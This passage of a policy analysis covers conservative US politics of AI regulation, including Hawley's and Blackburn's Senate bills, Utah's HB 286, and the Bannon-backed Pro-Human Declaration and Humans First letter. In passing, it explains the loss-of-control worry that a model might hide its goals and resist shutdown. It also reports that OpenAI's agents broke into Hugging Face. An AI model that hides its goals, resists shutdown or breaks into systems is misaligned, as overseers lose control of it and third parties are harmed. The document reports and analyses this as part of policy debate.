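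Liability has an advantage with conservatives because it needs no new agency. The Senate Commerce Committee's 2024 paper warned that a federal AI agency could become a censor, and that objection is hard to make against an ordinary lawsuit over a crashed hospital network. But liability is weakest against the largest dangers. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more.

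The hearing was a small but fair test of whether Republicans would support AI rules unrelated to speech. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues kept closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," although neither of Hawley's proposals would pause AI development. Ashley Moody of Florida showed more interest, raising fraud and harm to children and asking the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting.

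Some Democrats shared the worry about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers had only bad options. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, gave the best reply, doubting that a Chinese government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

### Blackburn's package

Blackburn presented her plan on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from her Senate office, describes "one rulebook" that would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She praised Trump for asking Congress to write federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". She was supporting a national law with a phrase, "AI amnesty", that Mike Davis had used against the moratorium.

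At that point she released only a summary. The full text came on 18 March 2026. Its title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, forms the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI. It was still a discussion draft the next day, when Roll Call (2026) reported that Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, had not introduced it. Several committees could have claimed parts of it, and most of the bills she had combined had not yet been debated and amended in committee.

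The draft has 17 titles. The table lists those that matter most here.

| Title | What it would do | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Makes chatbot developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Mostly content harm |
| **II** | Makes public companies and federal agencies report each quarter on jobs lost or gained because of AI | Jobs |
| **III** | Repeals, after two years, Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post | Speech policy |
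| **IV** | Enacts the Kids Online Safety Act | Content harm |
| **V** | Enacts the GUARD Act, on children and chatbots | Content harm |
| **VI** | Creates Hawley's testing program | Catastrophic risk |
| **VII** | Lets people sue AI developers over careless design or defective products | Harm of every kind |
| **VIII** | Requires yearly audits of some AI systems for political bias | Speech policy |
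| **XII** | Enacts the NO FAKES Act, on rights over a person's voice and visual likeness | Content harm |
| **XV** | Declares that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use | Copyright |
| **XVI** | Lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet "unbiased" principles | Speech policy |

Title VI of Blackburn's draft repeats the operative parts of Hawley's S.2938 almost word for word, including the minimum fine and the option of nationalization. It has the same weaknesses, including the lack of a passing standard and the failure to stop companies from running untested models internally. Most of her draft would take effect 180 days after it became law, a change that may be accidental, so the program would probably be open before developers had to join. Hawley's bill has no such delay, so in its first weeks a company could be required to join a program that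 did not yet exist.

The draft would go further than Hawley's hacking bill on liability. A developer would owe damages for an unreasonably dangerous defective product even if the developer had "exercised all possible care", the strict liability standard that Ohm recommended. But harm in this title includes reputational injury and emotional distress as well as death and property damage. A developer could therefore face a lawsuit over an insulting or false answer under the same rules that would apply to a wrecked power station.

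Title VIII addresses a conservative complaint, although its heading, "Bias Mitigation and Equity", uses words that many conservatives usually dislike. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems would have to hire an independent auditor every year to look for "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The Federal Trade Commission would decide which systems are high-risk, based on their use in areas such as education, hiring, policing and infrastructure. An audit might reveal, for instance, that a hiring tool marked down applicants who had volunteered for a Republican campaign.

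The title would require companies to undergo audits for bias and send the results to the commission, but it does not forbid bias. Title VI would similarly require frontier developers to undergo testing. A company that expects a federal agency to read about its model's political leanings will still try to change them. This is government pressure on models' output, even if its purpose is to protect conservative speech.

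Title XVI would write Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" into law and, like the order, would apply only to AI that federal agencies buy. Its principles list diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma".

### How much state law Blackburn would override

Blackburn's draft would preempt much less state law than she and MeriTalk suggested. She promoted it as a solution to the patchwork of state laws, and MeriTalk reported that it would preempt them. But states could keep laws that protect minors online more than the Kids Online Safety Act does, and chatbot laws at least as protective as the GUARD Act. The liability title overrides state law only where the two conflict. A general clause near the end preserves "generally applicable" laws, including the common law. Cruz had used that phrase in the moratorium, but Blackburn left out the burden test that caused their compromise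 to fail.

Neither Blackburn's title on frontier models nor Hawley's S.2938 has a preemption clause, and a developer could publish a safety framework for California and still submit its model to the Department of Energy, so California's SB 53 would probably survive both. Both bills would leave states more power than the FRONTIER Act, which would replace SB 53. Blackburn seems to have written something close to the federal floor that Trahan proposed months later, but she described it in the language of Trump's campaign against state regulation.

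Some people on the right took the description seriously. The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* complained that Blackburn treated state regulation as "chaos" and federal regulation as unity. The magazine belongs to the John Birch Society, which has distrusted federal power since the 1950s. The complaint fits the draft's title better than its text, but a federal testing program, an enlarged role for the Federal Trade Commission and national age checks for chatbots would give Washington a lot more power, whatever happened to state law.

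### The senators' records on speech

Hawley's interest in online speech is much older than his interest in frontier models. In 2019 he proposed the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act in response to complaints that social media companies suppressed conservatives. The bill would have removed Section 230 protection from the largest platforms unless they convinced the Federal Trade Commission that their moderation was politically neutral. In 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, which would have made it easier to sue companies over what their models produce.

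Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote the GUARD Act. In the version Blackburn included in her bill, every chatbot user would need an account, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. Minors could not use AI companions, which are chatbots designed to imitate friendship or other emotional relationships. A chatbot would have to remind users every 30 minutes that it is not human. Companies could face fines for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or solicits sexual material from children.

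The GUARD Act is mostly consistent with the distinction Vance drew in Paris between protecting children and policing opinions. But it would require adults to show identification, or something equivalent, before using a chatbot, and conservatives who fear surveillance might well object.

Blackburn's best-known work on online speech is the Kids Online Safety Act, which she also wrote with Blumenthal. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. The act would require platforms to design features such as infinite scrolling with reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behavior and sexual exploitation. Civil liberties groups have argued for years that cautious platforms would respond by removing lawful material. Blackburn's current text tries to address this concern by not requiring platforms to block any of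 minors' searches and by barring the government from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints.

Blackburn's complaints about AI have also been partly personal. In October 2025 she wrote to Google that its Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, which she described as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google then removed Gemma from one of its services. Her draft bill addresses both the harm of false accusations against named people and the unrelated risk that a model could help someone make a virus.

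Hawley wants to regulate what platforms moderate, what chatbots tell children and how companies test dangerous models, but he has put these in separate bills, so his risk bill deals only with the last. Blackburn combines such issues in one package. The two senators differ less than their bills suggest, because much of her package is Hawley's work. Title VI and the GUARD Act are his, and the liability title comes from the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat.

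Blackburn does not seem to object to a separate bill either. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on a website that tracks legislation, lists her as a co-sponsor of S.2938 from 19 March 2026, the day after she published her own text. She was evidently willing to support federal tests for loss of control without the audits for political bias.

This counts against a simple account of the censorship backlash. Neither senator had to stop caring about speech, or start trusting technology companies' claims of neutrality, to support rules on catastrophic risk. Their distrust of the companies gives them a reason to support rules on both. Keeping the two issues separate may matter less for recruiting populists like them than for keeping the Democrats they need, who can then support federal testing without also voting to call diversity a dogma.

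### Supporters and prospects

Hawley's bill began with bipartisan but very limited support. In November 2025, AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed one co-sponsor, a Democrat. Blackburn became the second Republican to sign on, after Hawley. Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support the bill at the September hearing, but he was already its co-author.

Blackburn's draft carried only her name, but it attracted more varied endorsements. Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* quotes the Authors Guild, a writers' group, welcoming the draft. It also quotes Mike Davis, who praised Blackburn for putting into action Trump's plan to "end the 50-state patchwork" and stop state rules on algorithmic discrimination. Davis had opposed a ban on state laws in 2025, but he accepted preemption when an ally proposed it alongside federal rules.

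Davis's endorsement also shows how a package can help catastrophic-risk policy. He backed a bill that would force AI companies to give the government their model weights and would have officials study nationalization, but he talked about other things. Writers and parents could do the same, so a safety rule that few voters have heard of might pass as one of 17 titles.

But each title also adds opponents. Social media companies want to keep Section 230, AI companies want to train on copyrighted work, civil libertarians dislike age checks, and many Democrats would reject the language on diversity. Any of these groups could block Title VI without having a view on AI testing. Fewer people have a reason to vote against S.2938, and its opponents have to argue about the testing program itself.

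S.2938, a narrow bill, has also stalled. Senate leaders sent it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025, and a year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had little reason to help a bill that requires federal tests before release. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and Hawley would have to reintroduce it.

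## AI safety bills in Republican-led states

When the Senate removed the moratorium, states kept their power to enforce AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors had said they needed that power to protect their citizens. Republican-led states have since used it mainly against harm to children, deepfakes and government misuse of AI. Of these states, Utah came closest to passing a law on catastrophic risk. A House committee there approved a frontier-model bill without dissent in early 2026, but the White House then helped defeat it.

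### Utah's transparency bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once managed technology sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026 and revised it that month. The revised text, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), sets out separate duties for addressing catastrophic risk and protecting children.

The first set of bills closely follows California's SB 53, with almost the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for such risks. Every three months, they would also have to send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

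The second set applies to large frontier developers that run a chatbot with at least a million monthly users, if minors are likely to use it. They would need a separate "child protection plan". The plan would have to address the risk that the chatbot will treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a person did it.

Under the Utah bill, a developer that discovered a model had escaped its control and become much more dangerous would have 15 days to report this to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If lives were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency. The 15-day deadline would also apply if the developer's chatbot had coached a 15-year-old in self-harm. The bill has no rules on political opinions, bias or misinformation.

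"Severe emotional distress" is the vaguest phrase in HB 286, and a cautious company might respond by making its chatbot avoid upsetting subjects with teenagers. The bill is therefore only a partial example of separation. But its chatbot rules are in their own section with their own definitions, so legislators could have deleted them and kept a working law on catastrophic risk.

A developer that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Employees whose company punished them for reporting a danger could sue for reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

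Fiefia presented the bill mostly as protection for children. He told the Deseret News (2026) that the same concern motivated it and a companion bill on chatbots, because AI was "already shaping kids' lives". In the House debate he described a teenager named Adam who, he said, had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), Fiefia blamed a company that had released its chatbot early to beat a competitor and had ignored its own safety procedures.

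The child's story also supports the other half of the bill, which regulates frontier AI. A company that skips its safety procedures to beat competitors might also skip its tests for bioweapons, and HB 286 would have made its promises about both enforceable. This gave Fiefia an argument for frontier regulation that didn't require his colleagues to believe in runaway AI.

### The White House memo

On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). In it, the White House called the bill "unfixable" and said it goes against the administration's "AI Agenda", but gave no reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked.

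During the floor debate a few days later, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside. It never received a final vote, and on 6 March the House filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50. The bill never reached the Senate, though some accounts say it died there. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said that lawmakers would keep studying the idea and that he understood the administration's concerns.

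Fiefia complained that the White House had told him little. "They basically mentioned that they're opposed to the bill," he said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill. Supporters put up billboards attacking David Sacks.

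An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a promise, made in Trump's December order and by Sacks, that its campaign against state laws would spare those on child safety. The complaint is politically fair, but the order's exemption applied only to the law that Trump wanted Congress to pass. Nobody had promised to spare rules on catastrophic risk, which made up about half of HB 286.

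By calling the bill "unfixable", the White House ruled out any amendment, which suggests that it objected to a state regulating frontier developers at all. Fiefia could have removed the chatbot rules if those were the only objection, or added a clause protecting political speech if the White House suspected hidden censorship. One unexplained sentence is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Sacks's attacks on AI "doomers" and with the complaint in the order about 50 sets of rules.

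In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest the pressure on Utah. They defended bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" as well as those protecting young people, and called such efforts consistent with conservative principles. The quoted phrase is much closer to the language of catastrophic risk than anything in the governors' letter of June 2025. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was sponsoring a bill to ensure that an AI could never be a legal person.

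*Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative magazine Washington Examiner, argued that HB 286 would not create a new agency or interfere with technical design. It also said the bill gave trial lawyers no private right to sue. The bill gave the general public no such right, but it did give one to employees who report dangers.

In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the Obernolte–Trahan draft's three-year block on state laws, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, Broadband Breakfast reported. He beat a sitting Republican senator in the primary and won a seat in the state Senate, so he can try again to pass his bill in 2027. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would block most of the first half of his bill but leave states free to protect minors.

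By September, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was asking Congress for rules much like the ones his state's House had shelved. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* lists his requests as mandatory reports of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the most advanced models. Cox also wanted to stop sales of key components to China. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and said Congress's response embarrassed him.

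HB 286 would have taken effect on 6 May, about two months before that attack. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to Utah, although it could have disputed whether the agents' behavior met the bill's definition of a critical safety incident.

On the day Cox published his letter, Trump responded to the general alarm about AI by writing that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that talk of danger pleased only China. Cox had stressed that he did not want to shut anything down.

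### Florida's AI bill of rights

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was perhaps the most vocal opponent of federal preemption among Republicans in office. When House leaders revived the idea in November 2025, he called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted his list of what states would no longer be able to stop: online censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, theft of intellectual property, and data centers that strain local power and water. He also said that people should be able to direct such a large economic and cultural change through their own legislatures.

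After Trump signed his December order, DeSantis insisted that it could not block Florida's laws, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*. He called a ten-year moratorium by Congress an "overreach" that put every state "in handcuffs", and suggested it might be unconstitutional (Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025)).

DeSantis announced his own proposals on 4 December 2025, with Megan Garcia, whose son had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, at his side. Under the proposals, listed in full in the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025), parents could read their children's conversations with chatbots. Companies would have to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI, and could not sell customers' personal data. Chatbots could not pose as licensed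 therapists, and insurers could not rely on AI alone to deny a claim. State agencies could not use Chinese AI tools. A second set of proposals would let local governments refuse data centers and would bar utilities from charging residents for them.

Nothing on the list deals with catastrophic risk. DeSantis said that "we cannot turn it all over to machines" and warned of an "age of darkness and deceit", but he did not propose any testing of frontier models. He also did not propose a rule against political censorship by AI, even though censorship was the first reason he had given for states to keep their powers. Florida already had a law against political censorship on social media, but the Supreme Court had sent the case over that law back to a lower court in 2024.

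The Florida Senate passed a version of the plan, SB 482, on 4 March 2026. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), minors would need a parent's consent to use a companion chatbot, and each bot would have to remind users at least once an hour that it was not human. The bill would also protect people's likenesses and restrict AI in schools before sixth grade. Companies that broke the rules could be fined $50,000, usually after having 45 days to correct the problem, according to Caputo's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026).

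Only two senators voted against Florida's AI Bill of Rights, but the House never took it up. DeSantis called a special session in April, and the Senate passed the bill again by 37 votes to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). The one opponent, Republican Erin Grall, thought it was too weak, partly because it did not let people sue. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to consider it. "This is bigger than just one state," he said, citing Trump's order and the need to defer to Washington (Route Fifty, 2026, *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills*).

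The Trump administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill, and that pressure may well have stopped it. But Perez might have blocked SB 482 anyway. He had been feuding with DeSantis since becoming speaker, and on the same day he also refused to take up the governor's bill on vaccine mandates. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that Perez's successor, Sam Garrison, told the House in November 2026 to treat the dangers of AI with urgency. The bill could therefore do better after DeSantis leaves office in January.

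### Texas and political viewpoints

Texas enacted a broad AI law, which its legislature passed before the moratorium failed. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, wanted to write a model law for conservative states. His first version put general duties on companies that made or used "high-risk" AI. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which banned particular abuses instead.

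MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* describes another provision of the new bill, a ban on AI systems that engage in "political viewpoint discrimination", for example by blocking a person's political speech or cutting off the money it earns. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told a House committee that Texas was trying to reopen a fight over social media that the industry had just won at the Supreme Court. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, made a similar criticism to Pluribus News.

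During the floor debate, the House replaced a section of the bill, probably this one. The new text, according to the Texas Legislature's record of the amendment, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the sole intent" of impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution. This gives conservatives much less than the original because the First Amendment restrains governments, and a private company that blocks a user's opinions does not normally violate it. A plaintiff would also have to show that the company built the system for no other purpose.

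The rest of the law is modest too. It bans AI systems made solely to produce child pornography or sexual deepfakes, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's survey *Texas 89th Legislature*. A company does not break the rule against discrimination just because its system affects groups unequally, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) called the result a victory for industry groups. The law contains nothing like SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk.

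The outcome fits the division of responsibilities that Texas state senator Angela Paxton defended during the fight over the moratorium, in which Washington handles national security and the states protect their residents, above all children. On that view, a state should act against a chatbot that harms a Texan child, but a model that could help a terrorist make a virus seems like a federal matter. A conservative could therefore take catastrophic risk seriously and still not want Texas to regulate it.

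| | Utah HB 286 | Florida SB 482 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk** | Safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Children** | Protection plans for large chatbots | Parental consent, hourly reminders | Ban on AI made for sexual images of children |
| **Political speech** | Nothing | Nothing | Viewpoint ban in an early version, probably replaced by a weak clause on constitutional rights |
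| **Result** | House set it aside | Senate passed it twice, House refused it | Law since January 2026 |

### The laws Republican states have passed

In 2025 legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states, the LexisNexis (2025) summary of a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures reported. Enacted laws are a better guide to what Republican states wanted. Ten from states with Republican legislatures came up in the fight over the moratorium or in the cases above:

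| Main subject | Laws | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice, likeness or intellectual property** | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, two Arkansas acts | 3 |
| **Children** | Arkansas's act on AI abuse images, the Texas law that Paxton defended | 2 |
| **Election deepfakes** | Montana, Arizona | 2 |
| **Telling customers they are dealing with an AI** | Utah | 1 |
| **Stalking with robots or drones** | North Dakota | 1 |
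| **Several subjects, including government use** | Texas HB 149 | 1 |
| **Catastrophic risk** | None | 0 |

These ten laws are a small and biased sample, since governors and senators cited several of them to make the moratorium look bad. But other evidence supports the last row. When Lori Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws that the FRONTIER Act would replace, it named only those of California, New York and Illinois, all states run by Democrats.

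New York's RAISE Act, which PYMNTS noted is similar to HB 286, requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and their plans for reducing the risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, far less than the 15 days that California allows and Utah would have allowed, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will require yearly independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described the audit requirement as the first in any state.

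### Why the Democratic states went further

Politicians' own convictions explain part of the difference. Nobody in Washington stopped DeSantis from putting frontier models on his list, or Capriglione from covering them in March 2025, nine months before Trump's order, but both men chose other subjects. Legislators can invite victims of deepfakes or of harms to children to a press conference, whereas the case for acting on catastrophic risk so far rests mostly on forecasts.

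Legislators' views on AI regulation do not explain the outcome in Utah, where a Republican wrote a frontier bill and a committee of the Republican House approved it unanimously. Party loyalty probably made the difference. Trump's order threatens every state with lawsuits and lost grants, but a Utah Republican, unlike Hochul, might also need the president's goodwill. The memo had no legal force, so the White House was relying on influence. Axios pointed out that even the Commerce Department's planned list of "onerous" laws was to cover only enacted laws, not pending bills like Fiefia's.

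The administration used that influence against frontier bills and also against Florida's bill, which was almost entirely about children, privacy and likeness. Dropping the rules on catastrophic risk or speech policy would not have protected a Republican legislator from White House opposition. This is the most discouraging part of the record for an alliance, although it concerns one administration and not conservatives in general.

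The evidence that lobbying mattered is strongest in Texas, where the industry testified against the viewpoint ban and the House then removed a section that was probably the ban. The evidence is weaker in Florida. A pro-AI political group gave $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds, then the favorite to succeed DeSantis, but Donalds sat in Congress and had no vote on SB 482. Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because companies lobbied in California too.

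Legislators find it harder to justify regulating AI developers based in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so its legislature can claim to be regulating local companies. A Utah legislator has to explain why a small state should write rules for companies based elsewhere. Still, Illinois has written such rules without being home to any of the leading developers.

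California's law also makes similar bills in other states matter less. A company that already publishes a safety plan under that law could have posted much the same document for Utah, so the frontier half of HB 286 would have added little to developers' existing duties. This overlap also weakens the industry's complaint about cost. For people worried about catastrophic risk, the bill's failure was a larger loss politically, because a Utah law would have made it harder to describe frontier safety as a project of Democratic states.

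## Bannon, Humans First and religious conservatives

Steve Bannon has his own audience and pastors have their congregations, so activists like them risk less by attacking the White House's AI policy than a Republican legislator in Utah does, who may need the president's goodwill. In the summer of 2025, these activists wanted Congress to leave state AI laws alone. Within a year, many of them were asking Trump to stop companies from releasing powerful AI models without the federal government's approval.

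These activists had defended the states against Washington and were now asking for a new federal power. For Bannon, this was largely consistent with his earlier position. He had opposed the moratorium because it would have left technology companies unregulated, and a federal rule could regulate them as well as a state one.

### The activists' reasons

People who work on catastrophic risk usually make a technical argument that developers could lose control of AI. Developers train a model instead of writing out its behavior line by line, so they can't be sure what goals it has learned. A capable model with the wrong goals might hide them and resist being switched off, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. On this view, the danger is an engineering failure that better engineering could in principle remove.

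Most of Bannon's reasons for wanting AI regulated would still apply if AI did exactly what its makers intended. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had spent more than a year warning Trump's supporters that AI could devastate employment, and a model that replaces an accountant is working as intended. Bannon also objects to the power of the people who own the models. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." A superintelligence that obeyed a company's every order would solve the technical problem but give those owners more power. Similarly, an obedient Chinese model would add to his fear of China because it would serve the Chinese Communist Party. He also fears runaway AI, as his talk of the "singularity" in June 2025 showed.

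Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, is mainly worried about transhumanism, the aim of using technology to alter or surpass human nature. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book on the subject, *Dark Aeon*. Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian and says he is not a fundamentalist, told Woolf that AI developers intend to build "a de facto God", and that even a committed atheist should find this disturbing. He would object to the project even if it succeeded and the machine always obeyed its makers.

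Still, unlike many critics of the industry, Allen accepts the technical argument's premise that companies may build something greater than the human mind. The investor Roger McNamee, one of those critics, told Woolf that a language model is only statistics applied to old data, and that AI could threaten humanity's existence only by causing mass unemployment and then a bloody revolution. Allen's view is based on theology, but it gives people a reason to test models for loss of control, which McNamee's does not.

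Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigned against the moratorium, thinks the question for the right is "man's place in the cosmos". The evangelical belief he describes, that nothing should supersede humans, is about humanity's rank. A computer scientist could agree that nobody should build a machine that outranks humans, but would usually argue that humans could not control it.

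Other Christian leaders have more ordinary worries. The ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked people to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. One of them, Jeff Grenell, has a concern that testing AI for bioweapons or deception would not address. He tells the pastors he trains to let AI write an outline but not a manuscript, because the content ought to come from their own minds and hearts.

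Bannon, Allen and Steinhauser agree with the technical researchers that companies should not decide alone whether to build a mind greater than ours. They would probably disagree if researchers ever showed that such a mind was safe, because the researchers would then have much less reason to object, while Allen would have as much as before. Researchers are not close to showing this, so for now the two groups can sign the same documents.

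### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

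Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the statement. Other signers included Susan Rice, a former adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A short preamble listed reasons for concern, from lost jobs and lost freedom to human extinction, so people with different worries could all sign.

The two conditions for lifting the ban suit different parts of this coalition. Scientists could meet the safety condition by solving the control problem, while the public support condition allows for objections that aren't technical. If most Americans came to share Allen's view that superintelligence is blasphemous, the ban would remain even if the control problem were solved.

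The statement did not mention bias, misinformation or any other speech issue, and it would not have affected any chatbot then on the market. Two of the best-known figures in conservative media endorsed it, which is good evidence that a strict rule on catastrophic risk need not sound like censorship to the right. Their endorsement is weaker evidence that they would support a law, because the signers did not have to say who would enforce the ban or how an inspector would recognize a superintelligence before a company had finished building one.

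### The Pro-Human Declaration

The institute then tried to get a similar coalition to agree on more at a conference held from 26 to 28 January 2026 at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reproduces a report from The Verge, describes about 90 guests who did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, pro-Trump commentators and people who had once tried to draft Bernie Sanders for president.

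The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March and contains more than 30 principles. Its clause on superintelligence repeats the October statement almost word for word. The declaration also says that powerful systems need an off switch, that companies should not build AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown, and that highly autonomous systems need independent review before anyone develops them. These are standard proposals among people who worry about loss of control. The signatories include Bannon, Bengio, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

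Religious and populist conservatives also got much of what they wanted. The preamble warns that the race to build AI endangers family, faith and community, and that "an influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to Allen's complaint. Other principles would deny AI legal personhood, keep companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and bar government bailouts of AI corporations. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused a catastrophe.

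The declaration handles speech very differently from the October statement. One of its principles is that AI must not curtail freedom of speech or religious practice. But it also calls for two rules about harm from content: labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and tests of whether chatbots make users more suicidal. Its organizers held the coalition together by giving each member something and adding a promise about liberty, rather than by leaving speech out.

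The declaration left out at least one subject that could have divided its signers, discrimination by AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, supported "the spirit" of the declaration and published its own supplement, which warned against discriminatory uses of AI and asked for protection of workers' civil rights. Trump and Cruz have both attacked state rules on algorithmic discrimination as a way of making AI "woke". Because the institute put its demands in a separate document, Bannon did not have to sign them.

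### The Humans First letter

In mid-May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter with a much more specific demand. Humans First, a conservative group, organized it. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime activist in the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and federal spending that began in 2009. Bannon and Steinhauser signed, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a conservative political committee. About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

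The letter's signers wanted an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before companies deployed them. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level."

The Humans First proposal is stricter than any law or federal bill on frontier models discussed so far because it would require government approval before a company could release a model. Even the FRONTIER Act would let a company release its model unless the Commerce Secretary ordered otherwise.

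The signers compared powerful AI to nuclear materials, which the government controls strictly, and to aircraft, which it certifies. The aircraft comparison is helpful, but aviation regulators know a great deal about why planes crash and check each new design against detailed standards. Nobody has comparable standards for a frontier model. Without them, an official might approve everything or hold a model back indefinitely because nobody could prove it was safe.

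Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the letter's list of dangers, which covers cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity and national defense. The signers were most concrete about models that can, or soon will be able to, help someone design a bioweapon, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also mentioned threats to children, workers and the American "way of life". Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their complaint that AI companies cannot be trusted "to police themselves".

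These are mostly dangers from people who misuse AI. Loss of control, which is central to the technical argument, does not appear in press accounts of the letter. The signers may have thought that hackers and bioweapons would interest Trump more than a machine with its own goals. That spring, those dangers were also easier to believe. Anthropic had restricted its new model, Mythos, to selected companies, organizations and governments so that they could use it to strengthen their cyber defenses.

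The letter almost keeps AI regulation separate from speech policy. According to the same accounts, the signers asked for neither rules about what AI may say nor protection for conservative opinions. But The Decoder reports that they listed "targeted disinformation" among the harms AI is already causing, beside cyberattacks and fraud. House Judiciary Republicans had treated federal work against disinformation as a cover for censorship. If officials could refuse to approve a model because it was good at writing disinformation, Bannon's side would have brought speech policy into the approval process.

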